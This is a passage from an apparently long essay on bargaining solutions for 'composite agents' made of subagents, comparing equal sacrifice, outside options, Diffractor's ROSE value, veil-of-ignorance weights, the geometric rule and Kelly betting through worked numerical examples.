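The proof doesn't cover unequal parties, so Anbarci and colleagues simulated them, varying their secure resources and their technologies. Equal sacrifice was still best for both parties unless they differed substantially. When the parties were very different, or the disputed land mattered little, sometimes no rule was best for both. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both. The Nash solution, which was too hard to compare in the proof, behaved more like Kalai-Smorodinsky than like equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus.

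These savings could be large. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that the costs of conflict considerably exceed traditional estimates of deadweight costs, the losses economists usually attribute to taxes and monopolies. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, find that arming depends on both the norms for settling disputes and the institutions that enforce property rights. A composite agent might therefore do as well by leaving less of the pot open to seizure as by changing the division rule.

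Equal sacrifice also has no advantage in the simplest kind of bargain. Suppose that two subagents divide a pot S, that every unit is worth the same to both of them, and that neither fallback is below zero. The first subagent's ideal payoff is S − d₂, because it has to leave its rival d₂, and the rival's is S − d₁. Equal sacrifice therefore requires

(S − d₂) − x₁ = (S − d₁) − x₂,

which simplifies to x₁ − x₂ = d₁ − d₂. Split-the-surplus gives exactly the same condition. In the arming example, the two subagents would still spend 20 each. So equal sacrifice helps only if the frontier, the set of efficient payoffs, is curved. For the parts of one person it often will be, since the tenth hour of work on a Saturday is probably worth less than the first.

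The rule also needs a common unit for measuring the two parties' sacrifices. Anbarci and colleagues measure everything in butter, but other bargainers may have no such unit. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating for a small company against a firm 2,000 times its size over how to divide a saving of $5 million. The large firm wanted 80% of the money because it cared less about each dollar and so needed more dollars to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that a firm that cared so little about money could easily give up 80% of it. Each side chose the principle that favoured it, the large firm equal gains and the small company equal sacrifices.

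Laboratory results are mixed on which principle people find more natural. Nalebuff cites a 1974 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which people dividing tokens came closer to equal sacrifice. But in one game from a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf, eight of the nine reported agreements were at or near equal gains. A composite agent that wanted equal sacrifice would probably have to adopt it deliberately.

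### Ignoring fallbacks that nobody would use

Bargainers might ignore weak fallbacks even without a rule designed to make them do so. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two parties who take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one version of the model, and because they worry that the talks may break down in the other. Each version has a single equilibrium, whose outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small.

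Suppose one party can also leave the talks for good and take something else, its *outside option*. Under the *outside option principle*, this option sets a minimum for its owner's share and otherwise has no effect. The pot is 100, the other party has no outside option, and the two would settle on 50 each if the owner had none either. If the option is worth 30, the owner still gets 50. The other party can refuse to give more, because the owner would get only 30 by leaving. If the option is worth 60, the threat to leave is credible, and the other party has to offer 60. Split-the-surplus would give the owner 65 in the first case and 80 in the second.

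The outside option principle removes the reward for improving an outside option only if the improved option is worth no more than 50. Above 50, each extra unit adds a full unit to its owner's share, whereas split-the-surplus would add only half. Raising an outside option from 30 to 70 therefore adds 20 to the share under both rules, and raising it further adds more under the outside option principle. Attacking a rival's outside option gains nothing unless that option was worth more than 50.

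In the arming example, if fighting counts as the outside option, each subagent gets 50 unless one of them can expect more than 50 from a fight. Against a rival that spends 20, a subagent does best to spend 12, just enough to keep the rival's fallback from rising above 50. The rival can then cut its own spending to about 7. If they keep responding in turn, spending falls to about 4 and then 3, at which point a subagent does better by heavily outspending the other and claiming more than half. It raises its spending to 12, and the cycle starts again. The two never settle on fixed amounts, but they spend less than the steady 20 each that they would under split-the-surplus.

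The outside option principle applies only to what a party gets by leaving the talks for good. What it gets while the talks continue still counts in full as the disagreement payoff in the Nash solution. For example, someone with an injunction against a noisy neighbour can enjoy the quiet while the two negotiate over lifting it. Parts of one person can't leave, so much of their bargaining strength probably comes from what they get during the talks. In the Saturday example, the parts get two hours of work and four of play until they agree. If the play part finds a way to enjoy the deadlock more, the principle doesn't stop it from gaining.

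*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless its owner would otherwise leave. The principle predicted behaviour well compared with the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. A broader study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993), varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Its results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions when the theory predicted larger differences. It seems safer to rely on the theory for the direction of an effect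 than for exact shares.

### Extracting surplus in random order

Diffractor's *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, is meant to remove the reward for threats. Diffractor first defines it for players who can pay each other in money. With two players, it is based on the following hypothetical procedure.

1. A random draw gives one player the *initiative*, and that player commits to a strategy.
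2. The other player would respond by doing whatever is best for itself. The leader pays it just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead.
3. The follower then makes a counteroffer. The leader will get what it would have kept after the second step, the two will carry out the best joint plan available, and the follower will keep the rest.
4. Each player's value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

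Let M be the total from the best joint plan, and Eᵢ the most that player i could keep after the second step. When player 1 leads, it gets E₁. When player 2 leads, player 1 gets M − E₂. The average is

x₁ = M/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2.

This is the formula for variable threats at equal weights, with the amounts the players can extract in place of their disagreement payoffs. A leader can extract the highest total its strategy allows, minus what the follower could get by maximizing its own payoff. Suppose the leader adds a weapon to its strategy that costs the follower 1,000 dollars whatever the follower does. The total and the amount the follower could get both fall by 1,000, so the leader extracts no more than before. Diffractor proves that the ROSE values all stay the same if every player is given buttons that destroy the others' utility at no loss to the player who presses them, however powerful the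 buttons are. The owner of the 1,000-dollar option now collects nothing, instead of the 500 dollars it collects under the standard theory.

Under the ROSE value, a player can still gain from having an action that harms others if using it would benefit that player. If the action would make its owner 10 dollars better off and cost the other player 100, it adds 10 dollars to the owner's ROSE value. Under the CoCo value, the same action could add 55 dollars as a threat, because that rule rewards the damage as well as the benefit. Arguably, the 10 dollars compensates the owner for giving up something it would have done anyway, rather than rewarding a threat.

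The case for ROSE is strongest when only one player can act. Suppose Bob has several possible actions, his favourite is worth 41 dollars to him, and Alice can do nothing but pay him. The ROSE value gives Bob 41 dollars and Alice the rest of the highest total they can reach together. Diffractor shows that only this settlement meets five conditions: nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves, the players waste nothing, duplicate actions make no difference, extra actions never hurt Bob, and the power to destroy utility at no cost has no effect.

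The proof starts with a different game, in which Bob can either press a button that produces the ROSE settlement or take any of his real actions that leave Alice at least as well off as the settlement does. Both players can guarantee themselves their ROSE payoffs, and there is nothing more to divide. Bob then gains the power to destroy utility, which doesn't change the settlement. He can combine this power with the button to imitate his remaining actions, so adding those actions doesn't change the settlement either. Finally, Bob loses the button and the destructive power. Losing options can't raise his payoff above 41 dollars, and his favourite action still guarantees him 41, so he gets exactly that amount.

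When both players can act, Diffractor has no equally convincing uniqueness proof. The ROSE value also satisfies monotonicity in actions, the axiom that stops people from gaining by disabling themselves, only for the player with the initiative. For example, in Kalai and Kalai's sprinkler story, watering the lawn is worth 1 to whoever does it and 5 to the other neighbour. Suppose an unwatered lawn is worth nothing to either. When both sprinklers work, each neighbour can extract 5 by leading, and each has a ROSE value of 3. If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the first can extract only 1, while the second can still extract 5. Their ROSE values become 1 and 5, so the second neighbour would gain 2 by breaking his own sprinkler.

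For games with more than two players, Diffractor first tried treating each coalition as one large player and paying each member the average amount it added as the group assembled in random order. This failed in a story about a shared house with a bomb in it. The bomb, which counts as a player, gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, unless someone pays it a dollar. Every coalition that includes the bomb has to bear this cost, so nobody wants it as a partner, and its calculated value is close to −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by exploding. The final version instead considers every ranking of the players from most to least initiative, works out what each player could extract under each ranking, and averages the results. Each player then gets at least what it could secure alone, but never more than its best outcome without payments, however much it does for the others. This limit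 may leave productive subagents poorly rewarded.

### ROSE points

The parts of a person often can't pay each other. For bargains without payments, Diffractor uses the slope of the frontier at a possible agreement as an exchange rate between the two parties' utilities. The agreement is a *ROSE point* if, at that exchange rate, both parties fall equally short of their ideal payoffs. This is an equal-sacrifice rule that takes its common unit from the frontier, so rescaling either party's utility doesn't change the outcome. In the square-root example, the subagent that raises its fallback to 60 gets about 70 units, which is between what it gets under equal sacrifice and under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

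Consider again a pot of 100 in which every unit is worth the same to both subagents, no share can be negative, and both fallbacks are zero. Each subagent's ideal payoff is 100, and each gets 50. If one subagent pushes its rival's fallback down to −40, the most it can get is still the whole pot, so both ideals stay at 100 and the shares stay at 50. Split-the-surplus would have given the attacker 70. If the attacker instead raises its own fallback from 0 to 40, its rival's ideal falls to 60, and the attacker gets 70 under either rule.

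A fallback therefore affects a ROSE point only by limiting what the other party could ask for. A subagent gains nothing by worsening a rival's fallback that is already terrible, but it still gains by destroying a good one. If the rival's fallback falls from 40 to 0, the attacker's share rises from 30 to 50. In the Saturday example, the work part still gains half an hour by hiding the games console. In the arming example, the fallbacks are never negative, so the ROSE point is the same as the split-the-surplus outcome, and the subagents still spend 20 each.

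Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both parties as the random-dictator point, as long as each dictator has to leave the other at least its fallback. Diffractor recommends this as a practical test of a deal. The deal isn't good enough if either party would prefer a coin toss in which the winner takes its ideal payoff.

### Conditional threats and rival solutions

Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value doesn't stop *conditional threats*, which cause harm only if the other player responds in the wrong way. Suppose the first of two players has only one strategy, and the second can respond generously or selfishly. A selfish response gives the first player 2 and the second 8, while a generous one gives them 6 and 3. The selfish response has the best total, 10, and the ROSE values are 2 and 8.

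Now the first player invents a strategy that differs only in that a selfish response leaves the second player with 0. The first player could extract 6 instead of 2 by leading with it, because a self-interested follower would now respond generously. The ROSE values become 4 and 6. A harsher punishment wouldn't change them, since the first player can't extract more than 6. Under the CoCo value, the same invention would raise the first player's payoff from 2 to 6.

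If both players become very good at this, whoever leads can win outright, and the average result approaches that of a coin toss to decide who gets its way. A subagent could still benefit from working on such strategies, although its own best outcome limits how much it could gain.

A bargain can also have several ROSE points. Diffractor gives an example with three, and a subagent would hold out for the one that suits it best. The parties could hold another round of bargaining to choose among them. Even the worst ROSE point for each party improves on the coin toss, so a failed second round should still leave them better off than the original fallbacks would, and further rounds should narrow the disagreement. Diffractor hasn't proved that this works, or that every game without payments has a ROSE solution.

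### The two kinds of strengthening compared

The table shows how much a subagent's share of a linear pot of 100 changes when it strengthens its position. The fallback that doesn't change is zero, and no share can be negative. The row for the outside option principle assumes that the fallbacks are payoffs from leaving for good. On a curved frontier, equal sacrifice and ROSE can also reduce the gains in the first two columns.

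| Rule | Raises its own fallback from 0 to 40 | Lowers its rival's fallback from 40 to 0 | Lowers its rival's fallback from 0 to −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus, or Nash with equal weights | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | +20 | +20 | +8 |
| Equal sacrifice | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Outside option principle | 0 (+10 if raised to 60) | 0 | 0 |
| ROSE point | +20 | +20 | 0 |

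## Weights chosen behind a veil of ignorance

All the rules so far measure gains or sacrifices from a fallback or some other baseline. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls instead asked which rules for dividing things up people would choose if none of them knew which person they would turn out to be, a device known as the *veil of ignorance*. For a composite agent, this means choosing the subagents' weights, and the rule that uses them, as if nobody knew which subagent would be strong.

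### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

In Harsanyi's version, a chooser assumes that she has an equal chance of being each member of the group, and picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this veil is thin, meaning that she knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person she is. If two subagents' utilities share a common scale, she would prefer giving them 90 and 20 to giving them 50 each, because an even chance of 90 or 20 has an expected utility of 55.

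The veil in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) hides much more. His parties do not know their class, talents, strength, aims in life, attitude to risk or generation. They know only general facts, such as the laws of economics and psychology. The same arguments therefore convince all of them, and one party picked at random could choose for everybody. A party that threatened to hold out for better terms would not know which terms were better for it.

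Rawls wanted to keep threats out because of cases like one from R. B. Braithwaite (1955). Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew prefers the cacophony of both playing at once to silence, and Luke doesn't. Matthew therefore has less to fear from a breakdown in bargaining, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him play whenever he liked. He concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", because justice has to rank claims by something other than people's capacity to intimidate and coerce. In a later book, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls wants fair conditions to eliminate "the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time within any society" (quoted in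 Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how to choose behind the veil. Rawls's parties use the *maximin* rule, which judges each arrangement by its worst position, so they would choose 50 for each person over 90 for one and 20 for the other. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objects that nobody should make ordinary decisions this way. A New Yorker who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one at home because the plane to Chicago might crash, however small the chance. Harsanyi also imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A doctor following maximin would treat the cancer patient because he is worse off.

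### A sum without a disagreement point

Harsanyi also reached a weighted sum without a veil. His *aggregation theorem*, as Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concerns a fixed group of individuals and a set of lotteries over outcomes, and has three conditions.

1. Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
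2. The overall ranking obeys them too.
3. If every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. If at least one individual also ranks it strictly higher, the overall ranking does as well.

The overall ranking must then order lotteries by the expected value of

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is individual i's utility and every weight is positive. The theorem shows that such weights exist but does not determine them. Harsanyi's veil supplies them by giving the chooser an equal chance of being each individual.

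To see what happens to the disagreement point, suppose that somebody insists on measuring gains over it. The sum of the weighted gains is

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ) = Σ wᵢuᵢ − Σ wᵢdᵢ.

The last term is the same whichever outcome the composite agent chooses, so subtracting it cannot change which outcome comes first. In the Nash bargaining solution, the disagreement payoffs are part of a product, so they do affect the choice. A composite agent that maximises a weighted sum ignores the subagents' fallbacks. The owner of Diffractor's 1,000-dollar option gets nothing for having it, because the option only lowers the sum and the composite agent never takes it.

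### What the veil leaves open

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) lists three unknowns that a chooser behind the veil might need, depending on the rule: the chance of being each party, the zero point of each party's utility, and the scale on which to measure it. Expected utility theory does not provide the last two, because adding a constant to a party's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the party's preferences the same.

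| What the rule maximises | Chance of being each party | Zero point | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of utilities | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Lowest utility | Only a list of the parties | Needed | Needed |
| Weighted product of utilities | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Harsanyi's veil assumes an equal chance of being each subagent, and summing their utilities makes the zero points irrelevant. But the veil doesn't determine the scale of each subagent's utilities. The scale matters as much as the chance because the rule multiplies the two to get each subagent's weight, so two subagents with equal chances can have very unequal weights.

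Garrabrant illustrates the danger with two characters from *Sesame Street*. If Cookie Monster gets a vast amount of utility from every cookie, maximizing the sum of utilities devotes nearly everything to cookies. Maximin instead devotes nearly everything to Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and whose utility barely rises above zero even in the best possible world. A subagent that could choose its own scale would want to look like Cookie Monster under a sum and like Oscar under maximin.

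Rawls avoids utility scales by having his parties compare shares of *primary social goods*, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. For the parts of a person, these goods might be hours, money and energy. This makes shares easier to compare, but it ignores how much each part benefits from an hour.

### The case for refusing to reward arming

The parties behind the veil have to choose between the standard rule and a *threat-insensitive rule*, under which the shares stay the same when the real fallbacks change. They can draw an argument with four premises from the arming example.

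1. No party knows which subagent will be strong.
2. Arming adds nothing to the pot, so whatever the subagents spend on it is wasted.
3. Each party wants the best result for whichever subagent it turns out to be.
4. The subagents will keep to the rule that the parties choose.

In that example, each subagent nets 30 under the standard rule but would net 50 under a rule that ignores fallbacks and splits the pot evenly, so the parties choose the threat-insensitive rule.

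The argument holds whether or not maximin is right, because 50 each is better than 30 each both on average and in the worst case. It also holds under other accounts of choice behind the veil, which lead to different weights but would not favour 30 each over 50 each. Lara Buchak (2017) defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, which gives the worst off extra weight but not absolute priority. Stefánsson (2019) finds that the veil supports a version of egalitarianism if the parties are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the probabilities.

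Rawls openly assumes that his parties can rely on one another to keep to the rule. But a real subagent may reconsider once the veil lifts and it learns how strong it is.

### What the veil has to hide

In the arming example, the two subagents are equally good at arming, so even a subagent that knew its own identity would prefer 50 each. The veil matters more when one of them has an advantage. Suppose that each unit the first subagent spends on arms is as effective as three units spent by the second. Under the standard rule, each spends 15, and the first has a three-quarters chance of winning a fight. The first gets 70 of the pot and the second 30, so they net 55 and 15.

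If the first subagent knows about its advantage, it will reject an even split, even before it owns any weapons. The veil therefore has to hide both the subagents' present power and which of them could become powerful later. Rawls's veil does this by hiding everyone's talents. Harsanyi's thinner veil also works. His chooser may know that one subagent arms three times as effectively as the other, but she has an even chance of being either one, so the standard rule is worth 35 to her and the even split is worth 50.

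A party can also know a good deal about which subagent it is likely to be without changing its choice. If it thinks it has a probability p of being the stronger subagent, the standard rule is worth 15 + 40p to it, which exceeds 50 only when p is above seven eighths. A party using maximin would not change its choice even then.

The two subagents could also agree to stop arming without a veil. A fixed split of 60 to 40 would leave both better off than 55 and 15, even if each knew exactly who was stronger. The veil also keeps their strength from affecting the split, so they have no reason to get better at arming before the shares are chosen. They would have a reason if they expected to negotiate fixed shares openly, just as they have a reason to arm before an announced date for fixing the disagreement point.

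But no part of a person can forget what it is, so somebody has to simulate the veil. Rawls says that anyone can do this by using only permitted information, though he concedes that people's own inclinations will probably influence the result. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suspects that an agent could bring knowledge of itself behind the veil by choosing how to model the parties. For example, a work part that does most of the planning might describe the play part as a passing mood. Subagents would then have a reason to gain strength again, because stronger ones would have more influence over the simulation.

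Harsanyi's veil also accepts the subagents' existing preferences, which past domination may have shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection about racially prejudiced preferences that segregation has fostered. In a person, the part that wants to play may have lost every argument for years and learned to want very little, so maximizing the sum of utilities would give it very little. Rawls's veil prevents this by hiding preferences as well, but the parties then can't calculate a sum of utilities.

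### When some arming is useful

Preparing for a fight can have other benefits. The habits that help the work part win an inner struggle may also help her finish things. Suppose each unit of arming, up to 20 per subagent, adds 1.5 units to the pot. Under the standard rule, each subagent spends 20, but the pot grows from 100 to 160 and each nets 60. Under a fixed even split, a unit of arming costs its owner 1 and returns 0.75, so nobody arms and each nets 50. In this case, parties behind the veil would prefer the standard rule, even with its arms race.

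They could do just as well by keeping the even split and using the pot to refund what each subagent spends on useful preparation. Refunding 40 from the pot of 160 leaves 60 for each subagent. If only the first ten units that each subagent spends are useful, the standard rule nets each subagent 45, an even split without refunds nets 50, and an even split with refunds for the useful units nets 55. So there is still a case for a threat-insensitive rule, provided that the composite agent can tell useful preparation from the rest.

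### Who counts as a party

The weights that come from an equal chance of being each party depend on how the parties are counted. If a person has one work part and one play part, each gets a weight of one half. If her love of games and her love of films count as separate parts, play gets two thirds in total, which gives subagents a reason to split. Garrabrant doubts that equal chances make sense even for people, because there are many people one could be and they "exist to different extents", particularly future people who may never be born. For moral theories, credence is a natural substitute for equal chances. For the parts of a person, the weights might be based on, for example, how often each part is active or how long it is likely to last, but a strong subagent could probably inflate both.

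Dropping the assumption of equal chances does not remove the problem. Maximin ignores the proportions, but applying it still requires knowing which parties exist, as another commenter on Garrabrant's post notes. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Buchak's argument also requires the parties to know how many people would occupy each social class under every principle they consider, an assumption the paper argues is untenable.

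Parties who are present can also agree to exploit those who are not. Rawls admits that his veil fails in one case. Because his parties know that they all live at the same time, they can decide that nobody has a duty to save for later generations, so he has to add a further constraint to prevent this. Similarly, the parts of a twenty-year-old could agree to spend everything before the part that will want a pension exists.

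These questions matter a lot for choosing the weights but much less for deciding whether to reward arming. When the subagents are equally good at arming, a party prefers 50 to 30 no matter how likely it is to be any one of them.

### A subagent left with nothing

Suppose the parties settle on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the composite agent divides a pot of 100 to maximise the weighted sum. If every unit is worth 1 to either subagent, each unit adds 0.6 to the sum if the first subagent gets it and 0.4 if the second does. The first subagent therefore gets all 100, as it would with a weight of 0.51.

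Behind the veil, a party with a 60% chance of being the first subagent expects 60 from this division and only 52 from a division of 60 to 40, so this division may look reasonable. But the second subagent gets nothing, which gives it the most reason to defect. In the arming example, each subagent expects 40 from a fight if neither has armed. A subagent with a share of 30 would gain 10 by fighting, while one with no share would gain 40. The others also cannot punish a subagent with no share by withholding it.

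The result is much less extreme if further units are worth less and less. Suppose that x units give either subagent a utility of √x. At the best division, moving a sliver of the pot cannot raise the sum, so

0.6/√x₁ = 0.4/√x₂.

The first subagent then gets (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as much as the second, or about 69 units to 31. Fighting also becomes less attractive. An even chance of 80 units is now worth only as much as 20 units for certain, so the second subagent would rather keep its 31.

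Diminishing returns are common among the parts of a person, but a designer can't count on them. Another reply is to *normalise* the utilities, for example by setting each subagent's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. This stops Cookie Monster from claiming everything by choosing a larger scale. It doesn't help here, because both subagents' utilities already run from no units to 100, and the first still has the larger weight.

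Normalising utilities can bring back the incentive for subagents to strengthen their fallbacks. Suppose the weights are equal and each subagent's scale runs from its real fallback to having the whole pot of 100 units. If one subagent raises its fallback from 0 to 40, its scale shrinks from 100 units to 60. Each unit it receives then counts for more than a unit given to its rival, so maximising the sum gives it the whole pot. Lowering the rival's fallback below zero has the same effect because it stretches the rival's scale. Both ends of the scale must therefore be outcomes that the subagents' strength does not affect.

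One could also reject the theorem's conditions. Greaves notes that critics, including the economist Peter Diamond (1967), have questioned whether an overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Under a sum with equal weights and linear utilities, giving the whole pot to one subagent is as good as tossing a coin for it, although the coin toss seems fairer. Rawls's parties have a different reason to refuse a sum. They will not enter an agreement that they could keep only with great difficulty, and an agreement that might leave them with nothing would plausibly be that hard to keep.

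The last reply is to multiply the utilities, as the geometric rule does, instead of adding them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and linear utilities, maximizing the weighted product gives the subagents 60 and 40. Neither can end up with nothing, because the product would then be zero.

Garrabrant connects this rule to both versions of the veil. Given the chances and the zero points, and assuming that everyone can be above zero at once, some choice of scales makes the outcome with the highest product maximise both the weighted sum and the lowest utility. In the example, the right scales measure the first subagent's utility in units of 60 and the second's in units of 40. The weighted sum becomes

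0.6(x₁/60) + 0.4(x₂/40) = (x₁ + x₂)/100,

which equals 1 however the subagents divide the pot. The sum therefore has no objection to 60 and 40, and this is also the division with the highest minimum, since it gives both subagents a utility of 1 and any other division leaves one of them below that.

But a product, unlike the sum, requires zero points. If the rule sets them at the subagents' real fallbacks, the second subagent can raise its share from 40 to 64 by raising its fallback from 0 to 40. To keep the rule threat-insensitive, the parties would have to choose the zero points behind the veil as well.

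## Geometric and Kelly-style proportional allocation

The *geometric rule* chooses the option with the highest weighted geometric mean of the subagents' expected utilities, each measured from a chosen *zero point*. It uses the same formula as the weighted Nash bargaining solution, with the zero points in place of the disagreement point. In the LessWrong series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) places the rule in a family of methods that also includes Kelly betting.

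### Why shares match weights

Suppose the subagents divide a pot S, every unit is worth the same to whoever gets it, and each subagent's zero point is getting nothing. The share formula for the Nash solution, xᵢ = dᵢ + wᵢ(S − D), then applies with every dᵢ at zero, so each subagent's fraction of the pot equals its weight:

xᵢ = wᵢS.

In *Respecting your local preferences*, Garrabrant imagines a person with two parts. Two thirds of her wants to save the world, and one third wants to play video games. The world-saving part first proposes to take all her time because two thirds is more than one third, and a weighted sum would allow this. The geometric rule gives that part eight hours of a twelve-hour day and leaves four for games.

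Shares match weights only when the subagents want different things. Suppose she could also design educational games, and an hour of that were worth 0.8 of an hour to each part. Twelve hours of it would give each part the equivalent of 9.6 hours, more than the eight and four they would get otherwise, and the geometric rule would choose it.

The rule can also handle choices that she can't divide. *Unpacking geometric rationality*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, works through a case in which the composite agent must take exactly one action and each subagent cares only about whether its own favourite is chosen. The rule picks at random, and each action's probability equals its subagent's weight. (Preferring a lottery to everything in it conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

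Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence in a moral theory that requires him to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence in a theory that forbids it. Proportional treatment gives him a 10% chance of pushing, which one of the three coauthors finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. They offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if he would act by lottery, but he then does whatever has the highest probability. That avoids the gamble, but the theory with less credence loses every choice on which the two can't compromise.

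Engineers know the geometric rule as *proportional fairness*. F. P. Kelly proposed it in the 1990s for dividing the capacity of a communication network. An allocation is proportionally fair if no feasible change would make the weighted sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses positive. The Kelly betting strategy is named after a different person, J. L. Kelly, but both rules maximise a weighted sum of logarithms.

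### Where the sum and the minimum agree

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, suitably scaling the utilities made the geometric outcome best under both a weighted sum and maximin. Garrabrant sketches a proof that such scales exist whenever the composite agent can randomise between options and can give everyone positive utility at once.

1. Let A be the geometric rule's choice, possibly a lottery, which maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. A gives everyone positive utility, since a single zero would make the product zero.
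2. Multiplying a subagent's utilities by a positive number only adds a constant to its logarithm, so A remains the best option. Rescale the utilities so that A gives everyone exactly 1.
3. Suppose some option B had a weighted sum of utilities of 1 + ε. Shifting a small probability p from A to B would raise the weighted sum by pε. Close to 1, a logarithm rises as fast as the number itself, so the weighted sum of logarithms would rise by about pε too. But A already maximises that sum, so B cannot exist.
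4. An option that gave everyone more than 1 would have a weighted sum above 1, which step 3 rules out. No option therefore has a higher minimum than A.

The proof calculates the scales from the answer, which makes the geometric rule look like a natural compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls. Someone who had already chosen scales for other reasons would have no reason to switch to these, and adding an option could change them. The proof also works for any zero points that everyone can exceed at once. With a pot of 100 and weights of two thirds and one third, it supports a division of 66.7 and 33.3 if both zero points are 0, and it supports 46.7 and 53.3 equally well if the second subagent's zero point is raised to 30.

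### Betting as proportional ownership

*Kelly betting* means staking wealth to maximise its expected logarithm. The usual argument for it is that, over enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly become richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses another strategy. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) explains that someone who always stakes everything on favourable bets, for example, will almost certainly go bankrupt.

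Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet. Suppose someone has 100 dollars, thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and can bet on either side at even odds. Betting all 100 dollars on heads would maximise her expected money, but would leave her with nothing if the coin landed tails. Garrabrant instead treats her two possible future selves as joint owners of the money. The self who will see heads owns 60 dollars and bets them on heads, and the self who will see tails owns 40 and bets them on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel out, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads.

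This is also the Kelly bet, and it follows from the geometric rule. If she stakes b dollars on heads, her self in the heads outcome ends up with 100 + b and her self in the tails outcome with 100 − b. Their wealth totals 200 for any b, so the two selves are dividing 200 dollars with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The geometric rule gives them 120 and 80, so b = 20.

The choice of zero point matters once the odds are unfair. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents per dollar. If the two selves bet separately, she would end up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Cancelling the opposing bets saves money, which the two selves have to divide. Garrabrant sets the zero point at having no money, which gives a net bet of about $17.90 and leaves her with $117 after heads or about $82 after tails, so the whole saving goes to the self who sees tails. If the selves instead measured their gains from what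 they would get by betting separately, $117 and $78, they would end up with about $119 and $80.

### When grouping makes no difference

At fair odds, it doesn't matter how one groups Kelly bettors. Garrabrant adds a friend who also has 100 dollars but thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails. She bets 80 dollars on tails, so together they bet a net 60 on tails. A third person has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. She therefore gives tails a 65% chance, and her Kelly bet is also 60 dollars on tails. If everyone had staked everything on the likelier side, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third person would have staked 200 on tails.

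The pair's net bet still equals the third person's bet after the coin lands. If it lands heads, the first two bettors have 120 and 20 dollars, and the third has 140. The first bettor had given heads six times the probability that the second did, so the third person now trusts the first six times as much as the second, which is also the ratio of their money. On the next toss, the pair's net bet and the third person's bet are both 8 dollars on heads.

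For a composite agent, this would remove one motive for internal politics. A subagent that owns a share of the influence gains nothing by joining a bloc or by splitting in two, since its parts would have to divide that share.

*Unpacking geometric rationality* finds that this breaks down once groups have fallbacks of their own. Suppose that each of two groups scores an option by multiplying its members' gains. Let B and C be the groups' scores for a joint option, and b and c their scores if the groups do not cooperate. If the groups then bargain with each other, they maximise

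(B − b)(C − c) = BC − bC − cB + bc.

Their members would maximise BC if they all bargained as individuals. The extra terms can change the choice unless b and c are zero. For example, suppose three subagents with equal weights divide 90 units. Each would get nothing alone, but the first two could get 20 each without the third. If all three bargain as individuals, with getting nothing as their zero point, each gets 30. If the first two bargain as a group, with 20 each as their fallback, they get about 34 each and leave 22 for the third. Subagents then have a reason to form blocs and to increase what those blocs could get alone.

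### The zero point decides whether threats pay

Like Nash's rule, the geometric rule rewards threats unless its zero points stay fixed when the real fallbacks change. The table shows how a pot of 100 is divided between a larger subagent with weight two thirds and a smaller one with weight one third.

| Zero points | Larger subagent | Smaller subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either, whatever the real fallbacks | 66.7 | 33.3 |
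| Real fallbacks, after the smaller subagent raises its own from 0 to 30 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Real fallbacks, after the larger subagent raises its own from 0 to 30 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Real fallbacks, after the larger subagent lowers its rival's from 0 to −30 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
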